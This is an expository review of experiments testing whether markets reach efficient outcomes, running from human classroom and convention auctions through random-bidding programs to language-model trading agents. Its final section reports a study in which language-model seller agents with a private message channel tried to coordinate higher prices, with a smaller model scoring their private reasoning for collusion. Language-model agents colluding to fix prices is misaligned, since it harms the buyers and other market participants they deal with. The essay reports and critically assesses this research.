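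Another collection of classroom data, covering 243 markets, supports the hypothesis less well. Prices nearly always moved in the right direction when supply or demand changed. Average prices were close to equilibrium about 70% of the time, but matched it only about 5% of the time. In about 60% of cases students made more trades than the equilibrium number, which wasted surplus, and units of the same good sold at clearly different prices. These markets are stronger evidence against the claim that prices settle at equilibrium than against Smith's claim about the gains from trade, because a few extra trades near the margin waste little surplus.

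### Bargaining at sports-card conventions

Smith wondered whether markets would do as well outside the laboratory. The best evidence comes from the economist John List, whose experiments Al-Ubaydli and colleagues review. List went to conventions where people trade sports cards and other memorabilia. He recruited dealers as sellers and visitors as buyers, 12 of each per market. The dealers averaged about ten years of trading experience, and the visitors about seven. List gave each buyer a private value and each seller a private cost for an identical good, and told them only that other people's values and costs might differ.

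The dealers stayed at their rented convention tables, and the buyers walked between them with a map, bargaining as they went. This resembled Chamberlin's market much more than Smith's, because there was no auctioneer or common list of offers, and a buyer could overhear only the haggling near her. Full efficiency required seven trades. In some markets values and costs both varied, while in others everyone on one side had the same reservation price of $13.50.

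Over 90 market periods, traders realised 90% of the possible surplus on average. The average was 95% in periods three to five, which implies a little over 80% in the first two. Traders needed some practice, even though many bargained for a living, but most of the improvement came within about half an hour. List found almost the same efficiency among pin collectors, in a market where most traders were women.

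List's results extend the hypothesis to markets where most offers are not public, although Smith had thought it important that all offers be. A later analysis of the convention data traced some of the remaining losses to relationships between traders. People preferred to bargain with others whose style resembled their own, and this sometimes helped traders get deals when they should have stayed out.

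### Does experience help?

List also ran markets with children under 13, who had presumably had less practice at haggling. Their average efficiency was 69%. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that in six sessions with 24 children each, efficiency went from 43% in the first period to 40%, 71%, 84% and finally 95%. The children's main problem at the start was making too few trades. They completed three on average in the first period, when seven would have been efficient.

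Children who already traded more than 12 times a month averaged 89% efficiency. Those who traded less than once a month averaged about 49%, with no steady improvement across periods (35%, 62%, 47%, 29% and 71%). Both groups had the same kind of private information and the same rules, so the gap suggests that the traders themselves also matter. But List ran only two sessions with each group and did not assign experience at random, so the children who chose to trade often may have been better at it to begin with.

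Among adults the pattern is more confusing. List ran four markets in which he varied the experience of buyers and sellers. Efficiency was highest, at 93%, when only the buyers were experienced, and lowest, at 82%, when both sides were. Experienced traders may be more willing to walk away from each other, even when a deal would have benefited both. The difference could also be chance, since List ran only one session per combination. It is statistically significant if each of the 24 traders in a session counts as a separate observation, but traders in the same market affect one another's results, so this is closer to a comparison of one market with another.

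List's larger set of experiments shows more clearly that experienced traders earn more. That alone doesn't make the market more efficient, because a skilled bargainer can gain by getting a better price out of someone else. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues treat experience as a proxy for what Hayek called entrepreneurship, an alertness to opportunities that others have missed. They conclude that it generally helps markets, with some exceptions. The four adult markets are too few to count as much of an exception, but they don't support the conclusion either.

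### Sellers who collude

Smith's warning about collusion turned out to be justified. In further convention experiments, List and Michael Price used four sellers with three units each instead of 12 sellers with one unit each. When the sellers could not conspire, efficiency was between 94% and 98% in every period. List and Price then let the sellers meet privately for a few minutes before trading, and some groups raised their own profits but reduced the total surplus.

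In some of the collusion sessions, they announced the exact price of every deal, and in others they added a random error to it. Average efficiency was 86% with exact prices and 91% with inexact ones, probably because a cartel has to catch members who secretly undercut the agreed price, which is easy when everyone hears every exact price. The difference was only marginally significant, and it disappeared when the buyers were experienced, because both kinds of market were then roughly efficient.

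This finding is awkward for Hayek, who expected better price information to improve coordination. The two conditions in Smith's conclusion can also work against each other, because public prices help buyers find cheaper sellers when sellers have no way to conspire, but help sellers who do conspire keep their agreement together. Collusion reduces efficiency even when everyone's values and costs remain private, so the problem is one of incentives, which Hayek had set aside.

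### Villages in Sierra Leone

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people who grew up buying and selling in rich market economies. Haushofer and Zurlinden (2013) argued against assuming the same results elsewhere, because economic behaviour varies considerably between cultures. In *From personalized exchange towards anonymous trade*, Bulte, Kontoleon and colleagues ran the experiment in 94 villages in rural Sierra Leone, where people had little access to markets. They varied whom people traded with and whether the trading was anonymous.

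Bulte and colleagues found that when people traded within their own village, efficiency was somewhat lower than theory predicts and than other experiments had found, and prices and quantities did not fully converge over successive rounds. Fiala (2014) puts efficiency in these markets below 90% and notes that changing how the traders interacted raised it only a little. By comparison, efficiency reached 97% in some rounds of List's experiments at conventions.

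Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe the outcome more starkly, as a failure to converge, and attribute it to inexperience. That explanation fits what List saw among children who rarely traded. But the villagers also differed from convention dealers in schooling, wealth and how they usually deal with each other, and an experiment in these villages alone cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of inexperience. Efficiency fell short of the informal 90% standard, but the villagers still achieved substantial gains from trade under rules that were new to them.

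### Compared with what?

An efficiency of zero means no trade at all, and Al-Ubaydli and colleagues concede that comparing markets with that is "somewhat of a straw man". An official who knew nothing about Smith's 11 buyers and 11 sellers could have paired them at random and let each pair trade whenever both could gain. The traders would then have realised $5.00 of the possible $7.50 on average, or 67%. That is a better baseline than zero for judging the double auction, which still improved on it considerably, reaching 93% and 100% in the last two periods.

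These experiments didn't compare the market with a planner, and a better-informed planner would do better. Keeping the cards the same from one period to the next would also make a planner's job easier. After a few periods of deals at around $2.00, an official could have announced that price and let everyone trade at it without seeing any cards, much like Lange's trial and error. This would work less well if conditions kept changing, but Smith changed them at most once in each experiment.

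Most of these markets also leave out production decisions. Sellers usually incur a cost only if they find a buyer, whereas a farmer has to plant before she knows the price of wheat. Smith tried one market in which sellers had to decide in advance whether to produce, and lost the production cost if they failed to sell. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than in his other markets. Shachat and Zhang, in *The Hayek hypothesis and long run competitive equilibrium*, studied the long run more thoroughly, with two kinds of production technology. Prices and output converged under both, but more slowly and less reliably than in the usual short-run experiments.

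The experimenters also decide what the good is worth to each trader. When people own real things, they often become reluctant to part with them. At a convention, List gave each person one of two souvenirs of about equal value, chosen at random, and a few minutes later offered to swap it for the other. If owning a souvenir made no difference, the share of people swapping the first for the second and the share swapping the second for the first should add up to about 100%. The total was 89% among dealers, which is statistically indistinguishable from 100%, but only 46% among other visitors. So inexperienced people may pass up worthwhile trades because they are reluctant to give up what they own, and assigning values largely removes that reluctance. Experience doesn't remove all such biases, though. In a different experiment, seeing their losses more often made people less willing to take a profitable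 gamble, and the effect was stronger among professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade than among students.

Finally, every unit in these markets is identical, so a buyer knows what she is getting. List sent buyers to ask dealers for memorabilia of a given quality, and had some buyers offer a low price and others a high one. The buyers could not easily judge quality. Before any independent company certified quality, dealers supplied low quality at both prices. Once certification became available, local dealers, who expected to see their customers again, gave better quality to those who paid more, but dealers from out of town did not.

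## How little intelligence does each trader need?

Smith's students and List's convention visitors could remember a price, learn from it and hold out for a better one. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much these abilities matter by replacing human traders with programs that lacked them and bid at random. The markets still realised nearly all of the gains from trade.

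### Bidding at random

A zero-intelligence trader is a program with no strategy and no memory, so past prices don't affect its offers. Each buyer bids a random amount between zero and what the unit is worth to it, and each seller asks a random amount between the unit's cost and a fixed upper limit. When a bid is at least as high as an ask, the two trade at the price of the earlier offer.

Gode and Sunder also ran an unconstrained version, in which the programs ignored their values and costs and so could trade at a loss. For comparison, graduate business students traded under the same kind of rules, according to Ladley's review of such models.

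Banning the programs from trading at a loss was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%, whereas markets of unconstrained programs fell well short. Since neither version learns or plans, Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and doesn't depend on traders' motives, intelligence or learning. *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (Gode and Sunder, 1997) again attributes high efficiency to a market's observable rules, provided that individuals follow them.

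### Why random bidders waste so little

The market with four buyers (values 10, 8, 6 and 4) and four sellers (costs 3, 5, 7 and 9) is small enough to check this reading exactly. If unconstrained programs keep bidding until nobody is left, all eight trade. The buyers' values total 28 and the sellers' costs total 24, so the surplus is 4 no matter who trades with whom. The maximum possible surplus is 10, so efficiency is 40%.

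Even with a ban on losses, all eight can still trade, but only if the buyer with value 10 buys from the seller with cost 9, and the others pair off as 8 with 7, 6 with 5, and 4 with 3. Random bidders almost never arrive at this pairing.

A simplified auction that runs in rounds shows why. In each round, every trader still in the market makes a new random offer. Buyers bid between zero and their value, and sellers ask between their cost and 13, a limit that makes the two sides symmetric. If the highest bid is at least as high as the lowest ask, those two traders make a deal and leave. The rounds continue until no remaining buyer and seller could gain from trading.

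The buyer with value 4 can buy only from the seller with cost 3. If she bids 3.50, hers is the highest bid only when the buyers with values 10, 8 and 6 all bid less (chances of 35%, 44% and 58%), which happens about 9% of the time. Even then, there is only a 5% chance that the seller asks 3.50 or less. In most rounds another buyer outbids her, and once the seller with cost 3 has sold to someone else, she has nobody to buy from. Similarly, the seller with cost 9 can sell only to the buyer with value 10. In 98% of cases, the first deal makes it impossible for all eight to trade, and 88% of first deals are between traders who would both trade in the efficient outcome.

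But giving priority to the best offers is only part of the explanation. The results below are exact calculations for this market under three ways of matching traders, none of which allows losses.

| How traders meet | Average efficiency | Chance that all eight trade |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs meet and trade whenever both could gain | 73% | 13% |
| Random pairs meet, make random offers, and trade if the bid reaches the ask | 93% | 0.09% |
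| The highest random bid meets the lowest random ask | 96% | 0.007% |

Most of the improvement comes from having traders make offers. When the buyer with value 10 meets the seller with cost 3, their random offers are compatible about 24% of the time, compared with only about 1% when she meets the seller with cost 9. So the most valuable trades tend to happen early even if traders meet in random pairs. Giving priority to the best offers then removes almost half of the remaining waste and makes the worst outcome more than ten times rarer.

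With priority, the programs realise the full surplus in 68% of cases. In another 30% they make one superfluous trade and reach 90%.

Random bidders need many rounds to find some trades. After the buyer with value 10 and the seller with cost 3 have traded, only about one round in twelve produces a deal. List's inexperienced children lost most of their surplus by making too few trades, and a program that keeps bidding avoids that mistake. Bidding is free for these programs, but an agent that pays for every message might do worse by the same method.

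### Who stops traders from making losses?

Gode and Sunder treat the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, think this is a mistake that has misled many economists. An auctioneer can reasonably refuse a bid of 12 from a buyer who has only 10 to spend. But for the ban to be a budget constraint, a buyer who values the good at 8 could never have more than 8 to spend, and there is no reason her budget should equal her valuation. To enforce such a limit, the auctioneer would have to find out how much she values the good and take away any money she has above that amount.

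Gjerstad and Shachat therefore regard the ban as a fact about the traders, who refuse any deal that would make them worse off. Economists call this individual rationality. On this view, comparing the two kinds of program supports the opposite conclusion to Gode and Sunder's, because both traded under the same auction rules and the difference in results came from the traders' behaviour.

This objection seems right, and it matters especially for Hayek's argument. An experimenter can have a computer block bids that would lose money because she assigned the values herself. Outside the laboratory, a central authority would need private knowledge to do this, and Hayek said no such authority has it. But each trader can avoid such bids by comparing an offer with her own value or cost. That takes very little reasoning, but a market of traders who can't do it may waste most of the surplus.

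Gjerstad and Shachat also note a precedent for this result. In 1975 Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter proved that if agents propose trades at random but never propose one that would hurt them, a simple trading process reaches an efficient outcome in finite time, as long as there are no externalities. The eight programs can fall short of efficiency because buyers can't resell units. If the buyer with value 6 and the seller with cost 7 have both traded, both would gain if the buyer could resell a unit to the seller at 6.50.

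### Prices that never learn

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices in their markets of constrained programs converge to equilibrium. But Gjerstad and Shachat compared simulated markets with human ones and found that the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people. They liken the programs' market to a grain exchange where one buyer pays $624, the next $371 and a third $736, with similar swings day after day.

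Prices tend to vary less towards the end of each period. In the eight-trader market, the first deal could be at any price from 3 to 10. If the buyer with value 10 and the seller with cost 3 make that deal, any price later in the period has to be between 5 and 8. The range narrows because the traders who could accept extreme prices have left. When everyone returns for the next period, the range is 3 to 10 again. Among Smith's students, by contrast, the spread of prices generally shrank from one period to the next.

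Average prices are closer to the equilibrium than individual prices are. Miller Risk Advisors' *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* reports that zero-intelligence markets were much more volatile than human ones, but that their average prices and quantities approached the equilibrium. In the eight-trader market, if each price is set halfway between the bid and the ask, the average is exactly 6.50, the middle of the equilibrium range, but this follows from the symmetry between buyers and sellers.

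*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average price among random traders departs from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric. Cliff's lecture slides, *Market-Based Systems* (2008), explain why. A deal requires a random bid at least as high as a random ask, so the probabilities of bids and asks determine the probability of each price. If the price probabilities are symmetric around the equilibrium price, the average price is close to equilibrium. Otherwise, it differs from equilibrium by an amount that one can calculate in advance.

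Suppose the four buyers face six sellers who all have a cost of 3. Because there are two more sellers than buyers, the equilibrium price is 3. Random sellers never ask less than 3 and nearly always ask more, so the average price stays above equilibrium however often they repeat the market. All four buyers still get a unit, so efficiency is 100%. Smith ran a market with human traders in which every seller had the same cost, and he paid the traders their profits. They bid the price down to that cost by the third period.

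### A trader that adjusts its margin

Cliff and Bruten asked how much had to be added to a random trader to bring prices to equilibrium. Their answer was a program called ZIP, for "zero-intelligence plus". Like the constrained programs, it never trades at a loss, but it also adjusts its profit margin in response to market activity.

A ZIP trader quotes the price *p* = *λ*(1 + *μ*), where *λ* is its value or cost and *μ* is its margin. A seller's margin is zero or more, so a seller with a cost of 5 and a margin of 0.2 asks 6. A buyer's margin is between −1 and 0, so it never bids more than its value.

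After a deal at price *q*, every seller that was asking *q* or less raises its margin, because it might have got more. A seller that still has a unit to sell and was asking *q* or more lowers its margin if another seller accepts a bid of *q* or if another seller's ask of *q* goes unaccepted. Buyers follow mirror-image rules.

Rather than jump straight to the price it has just seen, a trader moves part of the way. It first computes

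Δ = *β*(*τ* − *p*)

where *τ* is a target price, equal to *q* with a small random adjustment, and *β* is the speed of learning. It then blends this with its previous change Γ, so that one odd deal doesn't throw it off:

new Γ = *γ*Γ + (1 − *γ*)Δ

The new price is *p* plus the new Γ, and the margin changes to match. For example, the seller asking 6 might have *β* = 0.3, *γ* = 0.5 and no previous change. If it sees a deal at 7 and the random adjustment is zero, Δ is 0.30 and the new Γ is 0.15, so it now asks 6.15. After another deal at 7, it asks about 6.35.

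A ZIP trader knows its own value or cost, and otherwise sees only what everyone can see, which is the latest offer and whether anyone accepted it. It doesn't estimate supply and demand or model its rivals. But groups of ZIP traders came significantly closer to the human data than random traders did. They also adapted to sudden changes in supply and demand in the original experiments, according to *ZIP60* (Cliff, 2006).

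Other simple learning rules work too. Gjerstad and Shachat describe a program that uses recent offers and deals to estimate how likely others are to accept each price. It then picks the price with the highest expected gain, which is the profit multiplied by that likelihood. In markets of these programs, the typical standard deviation of prices was 1.74, almost the same as in markets of people. So traders must learn a little for prices to settle, but they need much less than the full strategic reasoning that theorists usually assume.

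### Programs against people

By 2001, researchers had seen markets of people and markets of programs both come close to perfect efficiency. Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM (2001) tested a mixture in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, letting people trade against versions of ZIP and of GD, the ancestor of the program that Gjerstad and Shachat describe. The programs consistently made significantly larger gains than the people. Trading also persisted far from the equilibrium price, which had not happened in markets of only people or only programs.

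Cliff's slides give average scores of 1.030 for ZIP, 1.023 for the modified GD program and 0.876 for people. Allocative efficiency can't exceed 1, so these scores must compare each group's profits with a benchmark, presumably what the group would earn at the equilibrium price. If people and programs would have earned about the same at equilibrium, together they captured roughly 95% of the surplus. Of the 12 points by which people fell short, only about 3 would then have gone to the programs, and the rest would be surplus that nobody captured.

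Later experiments make the programs' superiority look less general. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011), a review for the British government, includes new experiments by De Luca, Szostek, Cartlidge and Cliff. Earlier studies had given traders all their orders to buy and sell at once. When De Luca and his co-authors released the orders gradually, the programs were no longer clearly better. They attribute the programs' earlier success mainly to speed. Slowing the programs to human pace also seemed to change how the market behaved, but the researchers thought this needed more experiments.

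Speed can even be a handicap. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020), in *Speed traps*, replicated the IBM result only partially. Programs did better than people in balanced markets, which had equal numbers of human and ZIP buyers and sellers. In unbalanced markets, and in those with only one or two traders on one side, fast ZIP programs fell into what the paper calls a speed trap. The published version (2023) reports that programs built for speed often earned less because of their speed.

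### Which program wins?

Contests between trading programs mostly measure how much each program earns. As with List's experienced traders, one program's higher earnings don't necessarily mean a larger surplus for the group.

In an early tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, more than 30 programs competed for $10,000 in prizes. The winner, Todd Kaplan's "sniper", waited until the gap between the best bid and the best ask was small, a bargain appeared or time was running out, and then took the deal. It beat programs that learned, optimised or predicted prices statistically. But Cliff points out that snipers rely on other traders to make offers, so they do badly against copies of themselves, because each waits for another to name a price.

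Researchers have since announced a series of winning programs, but few have kept their lead. IBM followed its 2001 experiments with GDX, a program that outperformed ZIP. Another program, Adaptive-Aggressive, then beat GDX, and *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) reported that it also dominated in markets with people. Cliff later changed his mind, concluding in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* (2019) that Adaptive-Aggressive does not dominate. *Methods Matter* (Cliff and Rollins, 2020) reported that a trading agent with no intelligence routinely outperforms ones based on AI.

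These reversals may occur partly because the winner depends on the test conditions. In 2006 Cliff complained that nearly all contests kept supply and demand fixed, although economists admire double auctions largely for how well they cope with change. He suggested that a program that loses in a static market might win in a turbulent one. The winner also depends on the other traders, as the sniper's record shows. A more intelligent trading program therefore won't necessarily earn higher profits.

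### Efficient markets with uninformative prices

In a market of zero-intelligence traders, no trader learns anything from prices. Their private knowledge still affects who trades, because a buyer with a high value tends to bid more, and the auction favours high bids. If a buyer's value rises, her bids rise too and she becomes more likely to get a unit, even though nobody else has noticed the change. A market can therefore be highly efficient even when information flows only from the traders into the auction.

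Hayek's tin users also need prices to inform their decisions. Suppose a manufacturer can use either tin or a substitute that costs 8, and must choose his equipment before he buys. If tin sells steadily at 6.50, he should choose tin. But if he sees one sale at 9 in a market of random bidders, he may wrongly choose the substitute, while another manufacturer who sees a sale at 4 will choose tin. The tin market could be 96% efficient even if its prices led people outside it to make bad decisions, because efficiency counts only the surplus of those who trade.

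We can tell whether prices inform traders only by looking at how their offers change. When the good was scarce in one of Smith's classroom markets, the average price roughly doubled over four periods, so the buyers must have learned of the scarcity from the bidding. Buyers who bid at random would have drawn their bids from the same range throughout.

Agents whose behaviour is informative don't necessarily benefit from it. *Exploring Assignment-Adaptive (ASAD) Trading Agents* describes a variant of ZIP that also adapts to changes in the values or costs it is assigned. Markets of only these agents returned to equilibrium faster after a shock than markets of ordinary ZIP traders. But when the two kinds traded together, the ordinary ZIP traders earned more, apparently because they picked up a signal from the new agents' behaviour and used it at those agents' expense. Owners who choose programs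 by profit might therefore pick the ones that make prices less informative.

Gode and Sunder's result is still encouraging for agents with limited reasoning. In a double auction, they can capture most of the possible gains from trade if each knows its own value, refuses to trade at a loss and keeps making offers. The result also makes claims about cleverer agents harder to support. Language-model traders that reached 96% in the eight-trader market would have done no better than traders who made random offers and were barred from trading at a loss, and the figure alone wouldn't show that any of them had learned something from a price.

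## Do language-model agents reach the efficient outcome in the same auctions?

In most tests of double auctions so far, language-model agents have left a good deal of the surplus unclaimed, usually because they held out for a better price and missed the trade. They ought to do better, since even random bidders do well if they refuse to trade at a loss, and language models can follow that instruction and also learn from past prices. How much surplus they miss depends heavily on how the market collects offers and when it closes.

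### Smith's first market with new traders

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with people. It recreates Smith's first classroom market, with its 11 buyers, 11 sellers and equilibrium price of $2.00. In each run, a single model played all 22 traders. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each had ten runs of five rounds.

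The agents traded through an order book, a computer record of the best bid and best ask so far, instead of shouting across a room. At each turn the computer randomly picked an agent that hadn't yet traded that round and gave it the chance to make an offer. Suppose the best bid is $1.60 and the best ask is $2.40. A buyer who bids $2.40 or more gets the unit at once for $2.40. A bid between the two prices becomes the new best bid, and the computer rejects any bid of $1.60 or less. A round ended after 300 turns.

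Each agent saw its own value or cost, the best bid and ask, the history of offers and deals, and the results of its own earlier offers. The prompt included instructions to maximise profit and never trade at a loss, although the order book didn't block loss-making trades. The prompt also gave the number of buyers, sellers and rounds, but not the equilibrium price.

The table shows averages over the ten runs. Dispersion is Smith's measure of how far prices stray from $2.00.

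| Round | Efficiency: GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dispersion: GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Smith's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 79% | 83% | 20.1% | 27.6% | 24.7% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 59% | 86% | 70% | 22.1% | 18.2% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 56% | 89% | 66% | 18.6% | 12.6% | 25.7% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 36% | 89% | 58% | 18.8% | 13.6% | 20.9% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 67% | 91% | 72% | 15.6% | 11.7% | 28.1% | 3.5% |

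Only GPT-5.4 mini improved more or less steadily, as the students had. It passed the informal 90% standard in the last round, when the students reached 100%, but its prices still deviated from equilibrium about three times as much as theirs. Gemini never again did as well as in its first round.

If buyers and sellers were paired at random and each pair traded whenever both could gain, they would realise 67% of the surplus in this market. GPT-5.4 averaged 53% over the five rounds and matched 67% only in its best round. Gemini averaged 70%, hardly better than random pairing, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 87%.

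### Waiting for one more cent

The agents went wrong by making very small improvements on standing offers, most of them exactly one cent. That is the smallest improvement that gets an agent to the front of the queue, but another agent can retake the lead with one more cent. GPT-5.4 agents mostly kept this up until the gap between bid and ask had closed completely. Gemini agents accepted a standing offer sooner, when the gap was still about 50 cents on average.

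Creeping uses up turns quickly. Closing the gap between a best bid of $1.50 and a best ask of $2.50 takes 100 one-cent steps, so 300 turns allow at most three such trades. Many turns also produce no useful offer. Once the best bid is $1.90, for example, five of the 11 buyers can't beat it without risking a loss. It's not surprising, then, that GPT-5.4 averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round.

Missing trades explain only part of the loss. If the buyers with the highest values trade with the sellers with the lowest costs, the first five trades are worth $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00 and $0.50, and the sixth is worth nothing because the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both $2.00. In the fourth round GPT-5.4 averaged 2.2 trades, which could have yielded up to 64% of the surplus, but the agents realised only 36%. Either the wrong agents were trading, or some runs had several trades while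 others had almost none.

One-cent steps would make it more likely that the wrong agents trade. Random bidders with high values tend to bid more, which makes them more likely to trade. But if every buyer adds a cent to the last bid, a buyer with value $3.25 and one with value $2.25 make the same offer, so the first has no advantage until the price rises above $2.25.

GPT-5.4 mini was less affected by this because its buyers raised their bids faster. Nearly 40% of their improvements to the best bid were more than 25 cents, whereas over 90% of the sellers' improvements to the best ask were one cent. Buyers' values and sellers' costs are symmetric in this market, so the difference must come from how the model plays the two roles. Struski and colleagues don't explain why it plays them differently.

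At the start of a market, after one side had made the first offer, the first GPT-5.4 agent to reply from the other side also nearly always offered its full value or cost, which would have earned it nothing if accepted. Agents of the same model then haggled over single cents, but it's hard to call this tough bargaining when they made opening offers that gave up their whole profit.

Gemini was the only one of the three models whose reasoning was visible. When its agents made small improvements, they wrote more about strategy and keeping room to manoeuvre. When they accepted a deal, they wrote more about urgency and securing the trade. This fits the idea that they put profit first and focused on completing a trade only later. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its decisions.

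### How much of this is the turn limit?

Traders who hold out for a better price miss out on the profit if the round ends before they trade, so the result depends on when rounds end. Smith let his students trade until offers stopped leading to deals. Struski and colleagues ended rounds after 300 turns, even if the agents' offers were still getting closer, and they concede that a higher limit could have produced more trades.

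They reply that speed matters because a market that takes longer to converge wastes more along the way. That's fair, but the 300-turn limit is arbitrary. The study shows that these agents trade inefficiently within that limit, but not whether they would settle at the efficient outcome with more time.

The prompt may also have encouraged them to wait. It set profit as the goal but gave no advice on weighing a better price against the risk of not trading, and it mentioned a cap on orders without giving its size. However, the history numbered each turn, so from the second round on, an agent could have worked out roughly when earlier rounds had ended and traded sooner. GPT-5.4 made more trades in the second round than in the first, but fewer again in the third and fourth.

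Running Gode and Sunder's random bidders in the same order book would help. With 300 turns for 22 traders, each would get at least 13 turns on average, and they would probably finish most of the valuable trades because their bids vary widely instead of changing in small steps. If they did, the turn limit alone couldn't explain the language-model agents' results. Paying agents a few cents for each completed trade, as Smith once did with his students, would be another useful variation.

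An earlier experiment with the same market supports the suspicion that the closing rule matters. Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, gave Smith's cards to 22 separate sessions of GPT-4. They ended a period only after three final calls had brought no new prices. Their agents made six trades in four of the five periods and five in the other, which is close to the theoretical prediction and far more than GPT-5.4 made.

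Jia and Yuan nevertheless conclude that language models cannot reach equilibrium, because prices didn't settle steadily. Dispersion over the five periods was 4.2%, 20.0%, 11.3%, 11.8% and 2.7%. They attribute the swings to the models' inability to learn from earlier rounds, but they don't test that explanation. The last value is lower than the 3.5% that Smith's students reached, and the one series they report is too little data to show whether GPT-4 succeeds or fails. They also give no figure for efficiency.

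The human data are also limited, since they come from one class in one afternoon's market. But many later experiments with people support them, whereas the results for language models come from three models at their default settings. The most striking of these results, that the small GPT-5.4 mini did better than the large GPT-5.4, is also the least certain. Struski and colleagues stress that they didn't design the study to isolate the effect of size, and the two models may differ in other ways.

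### The same agents under different rules

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the same language models under different market rules. If changing the rules helped a lot, that would suggest the models weren't simply bad at trading. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85, so the largest possible surplus was 120. Each agent knew its own value or cost and the results of earlier periods. Each combination of model and rules was tested in ten markets of five periods each.

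In the call market, agents submitted sealed offers and a computer matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the double auction, agents arrived one at a time in random order, and each could accept the best standing offer, post its own offer or pass. In bilateral bargaining, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random. Each made one proposal, and they traded if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

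| Efficiency | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash performed perfectly in the call market but very badly in the double auction, where Claude Sonnet did better. Testing the two models in only one of these auctions would therefore have given the wrong ranking for the other. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini in all three auctions, whereas GPT-5.4 did worse than its mini version.

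As a baseline for these percentages, random pairs who traded whenever both could gain would realise 84% of the surplus in this market, much more than in Smith's market. The double auction averaged less than that, and the call market realised only slightly more. Bilateral bargaining used random pairs and realised 56%, so agents lost about a third of the gains available within their pairs because buyers bid too low or sellers asked too much.

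In Chupilkin's double auction, each agent acted only once per period, so nobody could improve an offer one cent at a time. Agents still asked for too much. But the rule is also harsh, because an agent whose offer finds no taker has to wait until the next period to improve it, whereas Smith's students could keep shouting offers until they had a deal. There is not yet a benchmark from people or random bidders for this version.

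In two further markets, only one side could name prices. Buyers got 84% of the realised surplus when only sellers posted prices, and 14% when only buyers did. The side that named the price did worse, as it did when Smith let only sellers call out prices. Both kinds of market realised about 66% of the possible surplus, mainly because too few trades took place.

More recent models can do well in a call market. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in sealed auctions with three buyers and three sellers, each of whom made a single, final offer. When agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 realised 97.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done poorly in the rebuilt version of Smith's market, reached 97%. The two markets differ in size and rules, so the comparison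 isn't clean, but the result shows that Gemini can trade efficiently.

Erdogan and colleagues then told the agents everyone's exact values and costs. Efficiency fell to 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 62.1% for Grok 4.7 and 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell less for GPT-5.1, from 98.9% to 91.0%, and barely fell for Claude Sonnet 5. With every model, sellers asked for prices further above their costs, and with nearly every model, buyers bid further below their values.

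If a buyer values the good at 10 and learns that the seller's cost is 3, she may bid 4. The seller has learned her value and may ask 9. Both know they could gain from trading, but they don't trade because each tries to take nearly all of the gain. In these auctions, the order of the bids and asks was almost perfect, and trading every profitable pair would have realised over 99% of the gains for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, but the bids were too low to meet the asks.

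This is further evidence against the complete-knowledge hypothesis. Full information only slowed convergence in Smith's markets of people, but it harms some language models much more, at least when they get only one chance to trade. The harm was greatest in markets where even the last worthwhile trade offered a large gain, because the traders had more to bargain over. In markets with narrow margins, exact information helped several models complete more trades.

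### Are the sellers colluding?

Language-model sellers who charge high prices may be agreeing to do so. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, with five buyers who valued each lot of metal at $100 and five sellers whose cost was $80 per lot. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In half of the first set of sessions, sellers could send one another a message each round, though the prompt didn't suggest using it to fix prices. All the agents in this comparison ran on GPT-4.1, and a smaller model scored the sellers' private reasoning for signs of coordination.

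When sellers could send messages, they tried to coordinate significantly more often, and their asking prices became higher and more alike. But it's much less clear that they gained anything from this. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the confidence intervals overlap. Total profit was lower with messages, at $451 compared with $613, although these figures are also very uncertain.

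Any price between $80 and $100 is a competitive equilibrium here, since all five buyers want to buy and all five sellers want to sell. Agrawal and colleagues call $90 the competitive price because it is halfway between value and cost. A price of $92 gives sellers a larger share of the gains from trade, but it doesn't show that they have suppressed competition.

Dividing the sellers' profits by their average margin gives roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Each trade creates $20 of surplus whatever the price, so the agents realised under a third of the possible surplus with messages and about half without. If these rough figures are right, messages may have lowered efficiency, but the agents missed many trades even without them. In List and Price's experiments with people, average efficiency was at least 86% even when sellers conspired.

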